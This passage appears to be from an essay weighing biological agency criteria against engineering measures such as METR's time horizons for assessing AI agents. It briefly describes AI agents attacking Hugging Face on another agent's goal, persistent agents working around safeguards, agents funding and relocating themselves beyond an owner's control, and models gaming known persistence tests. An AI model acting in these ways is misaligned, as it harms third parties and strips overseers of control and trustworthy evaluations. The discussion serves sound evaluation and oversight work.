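**Harm.** As *Math for AI safety* observes, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and it needs no standards of its own to do either. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking the website Hugging Face, pursuing a goal that another AI agent had given them. By the strict biological criterion, each agent's standard came from outside, as a thermostat's does. An investigator would also want to know who or what supplied it. The dimension becomes useful for assessing AI if it records the source of each goal and how many intermediaries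 it passed through, not only whether the goal is the system's own.

Persistence affects the risk of harm more directly, because a system that works around obstacles may also work around safeguards. Initiative matters less. An AI agent that starts work unprompted gives people fewer chances to check it, but a system that acts only when prompted can still do serious damage on request.

### Task horizons and the reach of goals

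METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each model it tests, a measure that looks very similar to the temporal reach of Levin's cognitive light cone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to this human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which its chance of success is 50 per cent.

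The horizon has grown quickly. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. This growth does not by itself show that AI systems' light cones are growing at the same rate.

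The time horizon METR measures need not match how far ahead an AI agent's goal lies, because METR measures tasks in human hours. AI agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might therefore find in a day a software fault that would take a person a week. Its result would count towards a horizon of a week, although the agent was never working towards anything more than a day away. A goal can also be much further away than the time spent working on it. A squirrel buries a nut in a minute or so, but if it does so for the sake of the winter, its goal is months away. Similarly, an AI agent could spend an hour drafting a plan for flood defences in 2100.

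The time horizon also measures tasks that METR assigns, whereas the cone is supposed to contain what the system itself works towards. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a physical cone, which contains the states a system could reach, from a care cone, which contains the states it is concerned about. The care cone may include states the system can never affect, as when a person worries about people in a distant century. METR's measure corresponds to neither cone, because it measures how difficult a task a system can manage when somebody else has chosen the task.

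The measure also has no spatial dimension. It can't be applied to a bacterium because it depends on how long a task takes a skilled professional, and no professional can be timed climbing a sugar gradient. It also varies greatly with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen. One model had a software horizon of nearly five hours, while a related model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar gap for judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful.

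Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single horizon estimate.

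An assessor could instead record how long a run actually lasts, but that is also a poor guide to goals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may only mean that the agent kept making mistakes. In one of its examples, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Those two changes mattered more than the other 96 actions, and the second was presumably not part of the agent's goal. An assessor concerned with harm would have to look at a system's effects as well as its goals.

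### The case for and against

The strongest argument for the biological dimensions is that they separate how competently a system pursues a goal from whether the goal is its own. When an AI agent works on a project for days, people easily go from saying that it pursued a goal to saying that it wanted something. A profile that rates persistence and the source of standards separately can give the agent a high score for persistence without implying anything about where its standards come from.

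Self-maintenance is also worth recording because it is close to zero in current AI systems. If AI agents earned enough to pay for their own computing and could move themselves to new machines, an owner could no longer stop them by ceasing to pay. None of the OpenLife agents came near this, but an assessor could easily check for it by asking how long a system would keep running if the people responsible for it stopped supporting it. Pezzulo and Levin raise the related possibility that parts of a machine could break away as cancer cells do. Engineers now build machines from parts with too little independence for this to happen, but that could change if they build systems out of many semi-independent agents.

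The most distinctively biological dimensions are the least useful for distinguishing between AI systems. Every current system scores nearly the same on self-maintenance and the origin of standards, and a reader could wrongly find a low score reassuring. Persistence, reach and range are more informative, but engineers can measure them without a theory of life.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by their autonomy (operation without supervision), efficacy (power to change things in the world), goal complexity and generality. The biological criteria add self-maintenance and the source of a system's standards, but they omit efficacy, which may matter most for harm. Two AI agents could match on every biological criterion even if one worked in a sealed test environment and the other had access to a hospital's network.

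Any list of criteria also gives developers a reason to train for a good score. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" without becoming any better at judging when it is. An AI agent could similarly learn to stop at every obstacle in a known test of persistence and go around the same obstacles elsewhere. Assessors would need to vary the obstacles and keep some secret.

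The biological list therefore seems more useful as a supplement to the engineering list than as a replacement. Decisions about supervision should rest mainly on efficacy, persistence, reach and range. Assessors can also record who supplied each goal, and treat any clear rise in self-maintenance as a reason to reassess the system.
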